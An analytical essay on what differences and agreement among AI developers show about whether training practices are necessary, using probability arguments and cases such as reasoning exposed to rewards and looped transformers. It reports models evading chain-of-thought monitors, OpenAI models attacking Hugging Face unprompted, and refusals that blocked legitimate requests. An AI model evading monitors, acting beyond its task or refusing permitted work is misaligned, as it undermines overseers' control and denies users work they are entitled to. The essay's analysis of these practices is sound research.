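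If the practices that are now unknown stay unknown, a refutation has to come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and accidental exposure of reasoning to the reward complicates it. Opus 4.6 is much more capable than R1, but training exposed its reasoning to the reward in at least 0.2 per cent of episodes, so it can't strictly refute the claim that some exposure is necessary. It is still strong evidence against the claim that developers must expose the reasoning routinely. An OpenAI model in which the company's scan found no exposure would be a counterexample to both claims, provided that the scan was reliable, which outsiders have to take on trust.

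Redwood Research distinguishes three ways of handling such gaps. A reader can assume that the missing facts favour the company, draw conclusions only from the evidence the company has shared, or ask whether the case would persuade someone who suspected the company of selective reporting. Redwood found OpenAI's case that its accident did little harm very reasonable on the first approach, somewhat weaker on the second and not at all convincing on the third. The second approach is the natural default for a table of practice, and the other two give the upper and lower limits, like the 20 and 80 per cent above.

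A company's silence can still be weak evidence that it exposes the reasoning, though the evidence is weaker the more common silence is among companies that don't expose it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company exposes the reasoning, and expects 90 per cent of companies that do to stay silent about it, compared with 60 per cent of those that don't. The company's silence should then raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 60 per cent, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. That might justify asking the company, but it is much too weak to fill in a cell.

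### Uneven openness

Developers disclose different amounts and different kinds of information. In this table, the deliberate exposures come from published recipes for open-weight models, and the accidental ones come from two closed developers that searched their own training and reported what they found. A company with no reported accidents may have trained its models carefully or may never have looked. Counting the lack of a report in its favour would be wrong, because that would reward it for not searching.

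Documents about how a model should behave reveal little about what its training rewards were based on. The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that six of eight developers had no detailed public specification of this kind: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Yet DeepSeek had published exactly what its harmlessness reward model received as input, while OpenAI, with a specification of about 28,000 words, had offered only a general assurance. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to specify the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. A company could do all of that without disclosing whether it used the model's reasoning to compute rewards.

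Developers withhold other facts for commercial reasons. To protect intellectual property, Anthropic withheld some details from its April report, including some next to its account of the error. OpenAI left the scale of its reinforcement learning out of its disclosure. Redwood Research considers this the most important missing fact, because 1.5 per cent of a very large run could be more training than most published experiments on the subject have used.

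An outside reviewer with access can establish some of this without publishing the training recipe. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of its pilot risk report on Opus 4 but had METR review it, and Redwood Research credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying what had happened to that model's reasoning. A reviewer's finding can justify the code "documented" if it describes what information the reward had access to. If the reviewer only passes on the company's assurance, as METR did for GPT-5, the code remains "stated".

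Because of these gaps, the known range of practice is almost certainly narrower than the real one. A developer may compute the reward with access to only a summary of the reasoning, or with access to the reasoning early in training but not later. If it publishes nothing, no table will include its method. So if a table lists no developer that gets a result in a certain way, it shows at most that none is known to have done so.

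## What differences between developers show

A single developer can prove that a choice is optional by getting the same result without it, however many others make that choice. If 99 developers remove virology papers from the training text and one leaves them in, but all 100 models score at chance on the virus test, then developers don't need to remove the papers to get that score. The 99 may still have good reasons to remove them, such as low cost or a wish for extra protection.

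An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example. Differences between developers can provide such a proof if the example is sound, but they can't support a stronger conclusion.

### Checking the exception

An apparent exception has to pass four checks, the first of which is that the developer's model is at least as capable in the relevant field as the claim requires. A model might be excellent at mathematics and coding but know so little biology that it would score at chance on the virus test whatever its developer had done. An overall ranking could still place it level with the other 99, so a test of ordinary university biology would be a better way to match the models.

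The second check is that the developer really didn't make the choice and that no other method has the same effect. A developer can make a choice without knowing it, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when their reward code accidentally had access to the chain of thought. It can also use another method, such as unlearning, to get the same effect as removal. That shows removal is optional, but not that a developer can do without both.

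Third, the developer must not have borrowed the result from another developer that made the choice. If a company distils a rival's model that was trained using human comparisons, this shows only that not every developer needs to collect them, and at least one developer might still have had to.

The fourth check is whether the developer has avoided the consequences of omitting the practice or only delayed them. A company that skips adversarial training might release a model that passes the same tests as its rivals' models, then spend a year repairing it as users discover attacks, or suffer a serious accident. Stating in the claim how long the result must hold deals with part of this problem. A model that scores at chance on the day of release may not still do so after a year of users' fine-tuning.

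Small doubts about each check add up. If an observer is 80 per cent sure that an exception passes each of the four checks, and the doubts are independent, the chance that it passes all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. With two such exceptions, independent of each other, the chance that at least one is genuine rises to about 65 per cent. A second exception is worth finding, even though one genuine exception is enough for the proof.

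### When one practice replaces another

Unlearning and the removal of papers can illustrate how two practices may each be optional when a developer can't drop both. Suppose developers have tried all four combinations, with these results:

| Papers removed (A) | Skill unlearned (B) | Model scores at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

The developer in the second row shows that unlearning is optional, and the developer in the third row shows that removal is optional, but together they don't show that a developer can skip both. If every developer that does neither would fail like the one in the last row, then doing at least one is forced, although neither is forced on its own. Removal is then forced for a company that has already decided against unlearning.

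This mistake is easy to make when people study one practice at a time. If half the industry removes the papers and the other half relies on unlearning, a survey of either practice will find many developers who don't use it. The gap between what developers have tried and what a newcomer might infer grows quickly with the number of practices. Five practices can be present or absent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If five developers each skip only one practice, a different one in each case, then each practice is optional on its own, but the developers have tried only five of the 32 combinations, and none has gone without all five practices. A record of practice should therefore show each developer's whole combination, because separate totals for each practice lose this information.

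The last row of the table also needs its own evidence. If no developer has tried omitting both practices, "A or B" is an untested claim. A regulator could then require one of the two as a precaution, but should let companies show that a third method works.

The substitute may also be something outside training, such as a filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers. Such a filter doesn't help a developer that plans to publish the model's weights.

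### Options that nobody uses

Methods other than those developers have already used successfully may also work. A new success can add to the list of methods known to work for a given result and level of capability. One company's failure with an untested method doesn't rule that method out, since the company may have carried it out badly.

*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Barak, 2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes three ways to guide a model's conduct. A developer can give the model a few general principles from which to work out the right action, such as Bentham's principle of utility, write detailed policies, or try to give the model a good personality. Barak associates OpenAI's Model Spec with policies and finds that Anthropic's constitution leans heavily towards personality. Neither company relies mainly on a few general principles, which leaves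 a gap in the range of practice.

That gap doesn't show that general principles would fail. Barak does doubt that they would work, but his reasons are different. He doesn't believe anyone can derive ethical decisions from a few axioms, and he thinks insisting on consistency at all costs may backfire. Ruling out an unused option requires an argument of this kind or a record of serious attempts that failed.

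### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The companies that published these two documents both sell leading models that mostly behave acceptably. If one company trains character and the other trains obedience to rules, neither approach seems to be forced.

The documents differ in style. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its model to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts. The company also gives reasons for what it asks, according to its *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

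OpenAI's latest Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, is organised around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the bounds set by both. A model can be faithful without following instructions literally. When comparing job offers, for example, it may take into account that the user once asked for predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

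Commentators disagree about whether the update brought the documents closer together. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the move echoes Anthropic's approach of guiding a model with written principles. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) still sees rules of action at OpenAI and an emphasis on character and virtue at Anthropic, and says that "if anything the contrast widened". It points out that OpenAI cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious, which OpenAI had classed as style guidance.

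Mowshowitz has the better case on overall style, because OpenAI already had written principles before October, so the parallel CNA draws was not new. But the documents have moved closer on one point, since OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations a model's instructions don't address. The need for such judgment is also a common reason for training character.

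The second check casts doubt on the inference, because each company also uses some of the other's approach. Barak notes that Anthropic's constitution contains a few hard constraints and other rules about safety, and that OpenAI's focus on rules doesn't mean it ignores values. Both companies' documents prohibit even white lies. The contrast therefore shows, at most, that a developer can vary the balance between rules and character.

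Even that conclusion depends on the companies' training, which the documents don't fully describe. Barak cautions that the difference lies partly in what each company chose to publish. Anthropic mentions "other guidance and training" that it aims to keep consistent with the constitution, so rules missing from the public text may appear elsewhere. When Barak gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts for a lecture, their answers were more similar than different, though one exception was that ChatGPT agreed to roast a short, balding computer science professor. A few lecture prompts are weak evidence about the models, but his caution about the documents doesn't depend on them.

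Comparing two developers can show that a training choice is optional only if they train differently and get the same result. If Claude and ChatGPT behave alike because the companies train them in much the same way, the comparison doesn't show that any of the shared methods are optional. If the models behave differently, the companies may have got different results, in which case neither company's example shows that the other could have got its result with a different method.

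Timing also makes developers harder to compare. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, and it was still exploring ways to train models to learn the values. Anyone who checks the latest documents against the models on sale is therefore judging the new Model Spec partly by models that OpenAI trained for an older one. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

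In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in the document. An automated grader scored each answer from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. They expected newer models to do somewhat better simply because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec since training the older ones.

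*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used long, adversarial conversations instead. On Anthropic's constitution, the violation rate fell from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's Model Spec, it fell from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o failed 28 per cent of the time in the other test of the Model Spec and 11.7 per cent in this one, even though this one was designed to be harder. The tests count failures differently, so comparing rates between them tells us little. The 2.0 and 3.6 per cent rates are not comparable either, because the two documents have different requirements.

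These figures suggest that both companies' models mostly follow what their developer wrote, so neither style of document is necessary for that result. The figures don't show that training on the documents caused the improvement. The audit could not separate the effect of that training from the effect of better post-training in general, or rule out that newer models behave better because they recognise they are being tested.

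### Differences in conduct

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, compared models' behaviour directly, without relying on what their developers write. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and used pairs of them to generate more than 300,000 requests in which a model could hardly satisfy both values. One request concerned an internet company deciding whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

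Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Other models scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured or opposed a value. At least two models differed meaningfully in over 220,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

The larger figure, nearly three-quarters of the scenarios, counts every scenario in which at least one of the 66 pairs among the twelve models differed, so any two models may disagree less often than that. If only one pair differed each time, the average pair would differ in about 1.1 per cent of all scenarios. The real rate is probably well above that minimum, but the result is compatible with Barak's impression that Claude and ChatGPT mostly answer alike. Zhang and colleagues also designed the scenarios to provoke disagreement, so ordinary conversations should show less of it. The scores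 may be skewed too, because the values came from Claude's conversations and Claude models did most of the judging.

Even so, the study shows that neither frequent nor infrequent refusal was forced on developers who wanted a leading general assistant on the market in 2025. In the difficult scenarios, Claude models refused up to seven times as often as other models, and companies were selling both kinds. Counting refusals can't settle whether adequate safety requires frequent refusal. Some refusals blocked legitimate requests, such as a general study plan for synthetic biology, and did nothing for safety.

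The study shows much less about which training choices are optional. Zhang and colleagues warn that the differences may come from pretraining data, post-training methods or other causes, as well as from specifications. Models from the same company also disagreed with one another, so a difference between two companies' models may not reflect a lasting difference in how the companies train them.

A difference between models may not even reflect a developer's decision. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. The scenarios where models disagreed most were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all five to violate it. Many of these scenarios exposed conflicts within the document, such as the one between assuming that a user has good intentions and withholding risky information. The models seemed to settle such conflicts arbitrarily. OpenAI may therefore have chosen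 GPT-4.1's emphasis on profitability, or the model may have happened to answer that way because its guidance was unclear.

### Is friendliness a target or a tendency?

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, an online post, uses differences between developers to argue that alignment is a target of training and not an attractor. Alignment here means roughly that a model wants what its developers and users would want it to. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points. If friendliness were an attractor, capable models would tend to become friendly even when their developers aimed only roughly at it.

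The evidence is a survey of 22 models from five developers. The author asked each model how much it would want to have more of each of 173 traits, such as honesty, deceptiveness and intelligence, and how much it would want to have less. The author asked each question five times, and the models answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The author also scored every trait from −2 for misaligned to +2 for aligned, then calculated the correlation between these scores and each model's answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's stated wishes matched the scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

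Anthropic's models had correlations from 0.62 to 0.72, while xAI's Grok 4.1 had 0.037, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since "honest" sounds nicer than "deceptive", a model could get a high correlation just by preferring pleasant words. A repeat of the analysis therefore controlled for how positive each word sounds.

| Developer | Correlation with alignment scores | After correcting for pleasant words |
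|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| Google | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| OpenAI | 0.55 to 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.52 |
| xAI | 0.04 to 0.34 | −0.29 to −0.09 |

The author reasons that an attractor would have pulled all five developers' models toward similar preferences, and Grok shows no such pull. xAI built one of the leading models of late 2025 without the pattern of answers that the other developers' models share. This example shows only that the pattern doesn't come automatically with capability.

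The claim is limited partly by how the author defined alignment. The author counted "obedient" and "docile" as aligned and "autonomous" as misaligned, so a kind but independent model would lose points. Grok also differed only partly from the other models. Every model surveyed, including Grok 4.1, opposed becoming more dishonest, harmful or hostile, along with about 20 similar changes.

A commenter on the post objected to generalising from Grok to attractors. Citing a complaint by Elon Musk, xAI's founder, the commenter suggested that Grok had been drifting towards the usual friendly pattern until xAI deliberately trained it not to. The author replied that the attractor must then be fairly weak, more like a moon's gravity than a black hole's. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks friendliness is inevitable, but it still implies that models tend towards friendliness.

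Grok's value as evidence depends on whether xAI omitted training for friendliness or trained against it. If xAI omitted the training and Grok remained indifferent, Grok would be evidence that friendliness needs deliberate effort. If xAI trained against friendliness, Grok shows only that a developer can remove or prevent it, not what would happen if a developer trained in neither direction. The other four developers can't provide that evidence, because they all trained their models to be helpful and harmless. The survey therefore supports the claim that friendly answers are not inevitable, but not the stronger claim that developers have to train for them.

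A model's survey answers may also differ from its behaviour. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative or more sycophantic, although users widely criticised it for flattery. When asked several times whether it wanted to be more scheming, Grok 4.1 gave both the lowest and the highest possible answer.

Survey answers are even weaker evidence about training. The author credits Anthropic with deliberately moving its leading model towards alignment, because the correlation rose from 0.615 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.723 for Opus 4.5. That rise may have been deliberate, or a side effect of training for something else. OpenAI's models range from 0.55 to 0.73, a wider gap than the one between those two Claude models, so even a large difference in scores doesn't show which training choice a developer changed.

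## What a practice shared by every developer shows

Suppose five developers have a certain result and all five use the same practice. With no exception to check, the strength of the evidence that the practice is necessary depends on how likely this agreement would be if it were optional. If the practice is necessary, agreement is certain, because every developer with the result must use it. If it is optional, each developer uses it with some probability p, and n developers choosing independently all use it with probability pⁿ. Agreement is therefore 1/pⁿ times as likely if the practice is necessary as if it is optional.

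An observer who starts at even odds, thinking the practice as likely to be necessary as not, should then believe:

P(necessary, given that all n agree) = 1 / (1 + pⁿ)

With five developers and p = 0.5, this comes to about 97 per cent. With p = 0.9, it is about 63 per cent.

### Cheap and obvious practices

Here p is the share of developers that would use the practice even if they could get the result without it. It is high for easy or obvious practices. For example, removing duplicate pages from the training text takes little work and saves computing time, so nearly every developer would do it whether or not it was necessary. When p is high, each additional developer that uses the practice adds only a little evidence that it is necessary, as these figures for an observer starting at even odds show.

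| Developers, all agreeing | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 63% | 51% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 74% | 53% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 89% | 55% |

When every developer uses a practice, that is stronger evidence that the practice is forced if developers have a reason to avoid it. Human comparisons are an example, because a company that could avoid their cost would probably try to.

Nobody knows p exactly, and agreement among developers is a reason to think it is high. Suppose an observer thinks that, if the practice is optional, p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. After five developers agree, the probability that the practice is necessary is 76 per cent, which is less than the average of the results for the two values of p, 97 and 63 per cent. If the practice is optional, there is now a 95 per cent chance that p is 0.9. An observer who treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as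 equally likely reaches 86 per cent after five developers and needs 18 to reach 95 per cent.

The method for limiting a model's failure rate after a run of clean tests also works here, and it needs no starting odds. Suppose a share q of the developers that could get the result would do so without the practice. The chance that five picked at random all use it is (1 − q)⁵, which is 5 per cent when q is about 45 per cent. So after five cases without an exception, almost half of such developers might still do without the practice. Twenty cases lower the limit to about 14 per cent. Even a limit of zero wouldn't prove that the practice is necessary.

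### How few cases a test needs

Political scientists used the same calculation to defend studies of a few cases. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of an article from 1998, uses the example of the claim that a social revolution can happen only if the state is in crisis. The rival hypothesis is that a crisis precedes half of all revolutions by coincidence. If the two are equally likely at the start, one revolution preceded by a crisis raises the probability of the claim from 50 to 67 per cent. Four in a row raise it to 94 per cent, and a fifth raises it above 95.

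These figures are correct, but some in Dion's table of required cases are wrong. Someone who starts at even odds needs 9 cases to reach 95 per cent if p is 0.7, 14 if it is 0.8 and 28 if it is 0.9, but the table gives 8, 13 and 29. The table also has identical rows for people who begin 70 per cent and 80 per cent sure of the claim, and the figures are mostly too low for the 70 per cent group. These errors don't affect the main result that a handful of cases is enough when p is moderate but far too few when p is close to 1.

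Dion concludes from the table that a critic who merely thinks such a claim implausible is fairly easy to win over with more cases. A critic who says that anybody who looks can find a state crisis almost anywhere is harder to answer, because this amounts to saying that p is close to 1. "Every developer does safety testing" is open to the same objection, because if a single afternoon of trying out prompts counts as testing, every company that has released a model will meet the standard.

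The way people find their cases can also inflate agreement. Theda Skocpol, whose work on revolutions is Dion's main example, came to the French Revolution through a literature on political development in Europe that already emphasised state crises. Drawing a list of AI developers from the signatories of a safety pledge creates a similar problem, because companies that signed it are more likely than others to use the practices it promotes.

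### Whether anyone has looked for another way

Philosophers of science have studied a related inference. Physicists have long trusted string theory without being able to test it, partly because they have searched hard for a rival and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask in *The No Alternatives Argument* whether failing to find a rival can count as evidence for a theory. Their argument has four variables, and three of them apply directly to safety training.

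| Variable | In science | In safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Number of alternative theories that fit the data and other requirements | Number of other ways to get the stated result |
| D | Difficulty of the problem, given scientists' skill and resources | Difficulty of finding another way, given developers' staff, chips and time |
| F | Scientists have looked for an alternative and found none | Developers have looked for another way and found none |
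| T | The theory agrees with all past and future observations | No exact counterpart |

The argument makes five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
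4. Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that scientists have already hit on the right theory.
5. These effects are real in at least one case. For some pair of numbers that Y might take, the smaller makes both a failed search and a correct theory strictly more likely.

The theorem is that F then raises the probability of T. The proof comes down to one equation:

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

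The sum runs over all pairs of numbers of alternatives, i and k, and all levels of difficulty, j. The probability of i alternatives is yᵢ, and that of difficulty j is dⱼ. With i alternatives, the theory is right with probability tᵢ, and a search at difficulty j fails with probability fᵢⱼ. Both brackets are at least zero if i is smaller than k and at most zero if i is larger, so their product is never negative. The fifth assumption makes at least one product positive. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives but aren't certain of it.

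The argument can be shorter for safety training because developers, unlike scientists testing a theory, already know that their practice works. They want to know whether anything else would. A practice is forced if Y is zero. A search for alternatives must fail if there are none, so the strength of the evidence from a failed search depends only on s, the chance that the search would have found another way if one existed. Starting from even odds, a failed search raises the probability that the practice is forced to 1/(2 − s), which is 91 per cent if s is 0.9 and 67 per cent if s is 0.5. If nobody looked, s is zero and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

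A practice can be universal even if no developer has looked for an alternative. Companies search for substitutes when a practice is expensive, slow or unpopular with customers, and they have little reason to replace one that costs almost nothing. Good signs of a serious search are published attempts that failed, several groups trying different methods, and enough computing power to give those methods a fair chance. Outsiders see only part of the search, because companies seldom publish failures and may keep successes secret.

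Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search is evidence both that there are few alternatives and that the problem is hard, and that it may support the second conclusion more strongly. Suppose an observer is 90 per cent sure that another way to get some safety result exists and thinks the search for it is equally likely to be easy or hard. If another way exists, an easy search finds it 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 10 per cent of the time. After a failed search, the probability that no other way exists rises from 10 to only 18 per cent, while the probability that the search is hard rises from 50 to 83 per cent. This observer should conclude mainly that developers need more time or better researchers.

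### Objections to the argument

The second assumption, that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, is doubtful for AI. For example, there may be few ways to produce a model that resists every attack users can devise, and each may be hard to find. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (Herzberg, 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without this assumption, so the argument still holds, although the example above would need different numbers.

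Menon raises a more damaging objection in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018). The theorem guarantees that confidence in the theory increases, but the increase may be negligible. If s is 0.01, a failed search raises an observer's confidence from 50 per cent to about 50.3. So the theorem gives no reason to treat a practice as forced without a further argument, based on the history of the search, that s is large.

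van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against an empiricist, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without observations of the things it describes. This objection is weaker for safety training. A claim that a practice is forced is about what developers can do, and their attempts to do without the practice are direct observations of that.

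Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about the burden of proof. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Ian Hacking discussed the idea that physics might have developed without quarks and been just as successful. Contingentists accept this idea, and their opponents, inevitabilists, often reply that contingentists should produce the rival physics or drop the claim. Léna Soler, in a chapter of *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015), argued that contingentists needn't accept this demand to "put up or shut up". One difficulty with the demand is that actual physics took thousands of people many decades and a great deal of money, which no philosopher can match.

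The demand is fairer in AI, where developing a rival recipe can take months instead of decades and researchers can try many ideas on small models. But if only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models and all of them prefer the same practice, a critic outside those companies can't produce a counterexample among such models. The critic can still fairly say that nobody has shown the practice to be forced, but needs a working alternative, or a good argument that one exists, to call it optional.

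### The recipe of 2022

The history of post-training is a test of the inference from agreement to necessity. InstructGPT's three steps were supervised fine-tuning, a reward model trained on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all described versions of this recipe. An observer who started at even odds and took p to be 0.5 would have been 94 per cent sure that any given step was necessary for a leading assistant.

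Developers soon replaced or dropped parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already replaced human comparisons with a model's judgments for harmlessness, though not for helpfulness. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford published in May 2023, removed the need to train a separate reward model and then run reinforcement learning. Meta used it for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, along with supervised fine-tuning and a reward model to select good answers for further training. Meta reported that the model was competitive with GPT-4, so reinforcement learning was not a forced choice for an assistant at that level.

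In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which kept reinforcement learning but dropped the other two steps, supervised fine-tuning and training a reward model. DeepSeek started from a base model and used a program to reward only correct answers and a required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Reaching that score therefore did not require either of the dropped steps.

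However, R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek brought back supervised fine-tuning for R1. So the observer of 2023 was wrong about reinforcement learning but has not yet been refuted about supervised fine-tuning, provided the claim is about producing a good general assistant. Each of the three steps has been dropped by at least one developer, but Meta and DeepSeek dropped different steps for Llama 3.1 and R1-Zero and got different results, and neither dropped all three.

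The observer could have done better by looking beyond finished products. Direct preference optimisation had already been published by the end of 2023, when the large companies still seemed to agree. The published tests used only models much smaller than the leading assistants, so they didn't yet refute the claim about those assistants, but the method was a good reason to lower the estimate.

Past cases can also inform the starting odds that a shared practice is forced. Dawid and colleagues suggest that if earlier theories in a research programme were mostly successful, scientists can infer that such problems tend to have few solutions and assume the same about the next one. In AI training, the same reasoning supports lower starting odds, because researchers with a reason to replace a shared practice have several times done so within two or three years. An observer who started at 20 per cent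 instead of 50 would have reached 80 per cent at the end of 2023 instead of 94.

These cases are a biased sample, however, because people remember the practices that a developer famously dropped better than the ones that every developer kept. A fair test would be to list every practice that the leading developers shared on a given date, note which developers had a reason to replace each one, and count how many were still universal some years later.

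### Reasoning in written steps

A more recent case concerns how much of a model's reasoning takes place in text. An ordinary language model passes each token once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence. Nobody can read that computation directly. To reason for longer, the model has to write down intermediate steps and build on them, and monitors can read those steps. Until 2026, the leading developers' reasoning models all appeared to work this way.

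A looped transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, sends its intermediate results through some of the same layers again before it writes the next token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model with 22 blocks of layers. It runs through all 22 blocks twice, so it performs 44 steps of computation before writing each token but stores the weights of only 22 blocks.

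The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in early September 2026 that OpenAI had used the technique in GPT-6 Astra. Astra still writes a chain of thought, and *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique's use to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra is looped, but points out that OpenAI hasn't officially confirmed it and that Pachocki's remark would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

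The earlier agreement was never good evidence that capable models had to reason in writing, because developers had another motive for it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces a comment in which Zvi Mowshowitz described a "taboo" that OpenAI and Anthropic had fought to establish so that reasoning could be monitored. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Kahn quotes, called it one of the industry's few red lines. If developers avoid a method because they think it is dangerous, p is close to 1 however well the method works, so their avoidance is not evidence that it fails.

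Researchers had known of the alternative for years. The Universal Transformer reused its layers in this way in 2018, and several small looped models were available before Astra. Looping could also save money. A study Raschka describes estimates that looped models need roughly 7 to 18 per cent less computing power in training to predict text equally accurately. The agreement depended on the leading companies continuing to forgo that saving.

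Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research feared that developers would scale the technique until models did almost all their reasoning out of sight. Others told Kahn that OpenAI's example would normalize the technique. Two more companies announced looped models in November, Thinking Machines Lab with Inkling 2 Mini and, three days later, Z.ai with GLM-5.4. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that its model runs its middle layers three times for every token and so reaches the right answer with fewer tokens. The two companies may have followed OpenAI or the published research, and their timing alone can't show which.

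GLM-5.4 adds little evidence about capability so far. Z.ai says the 750-billion-parameter model matches others three or four times its size, but Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, found no benchmark scores in the announcement. Astra is the better counterexample if the reports about it are right, because it was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. It would show that a model can reach that level of capability without keeping to a single pass through its layers.

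A single pass may still be forced if developers want reasoning that humans can monitor well. Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it writes in its chain of thought, is less likely to include anything incriminating, and sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. But OpenAI doesn't attribute this to looping. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) offers other causes, including models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning and to solve problems without writing anything down. Separating these causes from looping would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they loop.

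### A practice that has lasted

Some shared practices have survived since 2022. Pachocki describes one that is still a core part of how companies make assistants. During reinforcement learning, they reward a model for behavior that fits a set of preferences or a written specification, usually with another AI model as the judge. The details have changed a great deal since InstructGPT, and Llama 3.1 did not use reinforcement learning. But no leading general assistant is known to have been made without the broader practice of judging samples of a model's behavior and training it towards the better ones.

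By itself, this agreement is weak evidence that the practice is necessary. Judging a model's conduct costs little compared with pretraining, customers prefer polite and useful models, and any company that wants to control what its product does would probably use the practice even if it weren't necessary. If each developer independently had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, agreement among ten would raise the probability that the practice is necessary from 50 per cent to only 63 per cent. Base models and R1-Zero, which never had such training, make poor assistants, and that is a better reason to think some form of it is necessary.

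Even if the practice is necessary, every leading developer could share it and still lack adequate safety. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. According to Pachocki, the models respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. He says rewarding good conduct works very well in the average case but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. He also believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

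Agreement also does not show that a practice is effective, meaning that it makes the result more likely or improves it. Measuring an effect requires comparing models with the practice to models without it, and when every developer uses the practice, there are no models without it. If ten companies all add the same paragraph about honesty to their training data and all ten models are fairly honest, the paragraph may be responsible for most of that honesty or for none of it.

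## How many of the developers count as independent cases

The figure of 97 per cent for five agreeing developers depends on each having chosen separately. Suppose instead that one company adopted adversarial training for its own reasons and four others copied it. The four would have adopted it whether or not it was necessary, so they add almost nothing to the evidence from the first company, and the five together count as little more than one independent case.

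### Galton's problem

Anthropologists ran into this difficulty in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*, Tylor (1889) tabulated the marriage and descent customs of about 350 peoples. He found, for example, that 14 peoples both named a father after his child and required a husband to avoid his wife's relatives, when only four would be expected by chance. He hoped to infer from such patterns causes that act on all of humanity.

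The statistician Francis Galton objected that peoples may share a custom because they borrowed it or inherited it from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics* explains that, in his view, customs from one source are copies of the same original. Social scientists now call this Galton's problem.

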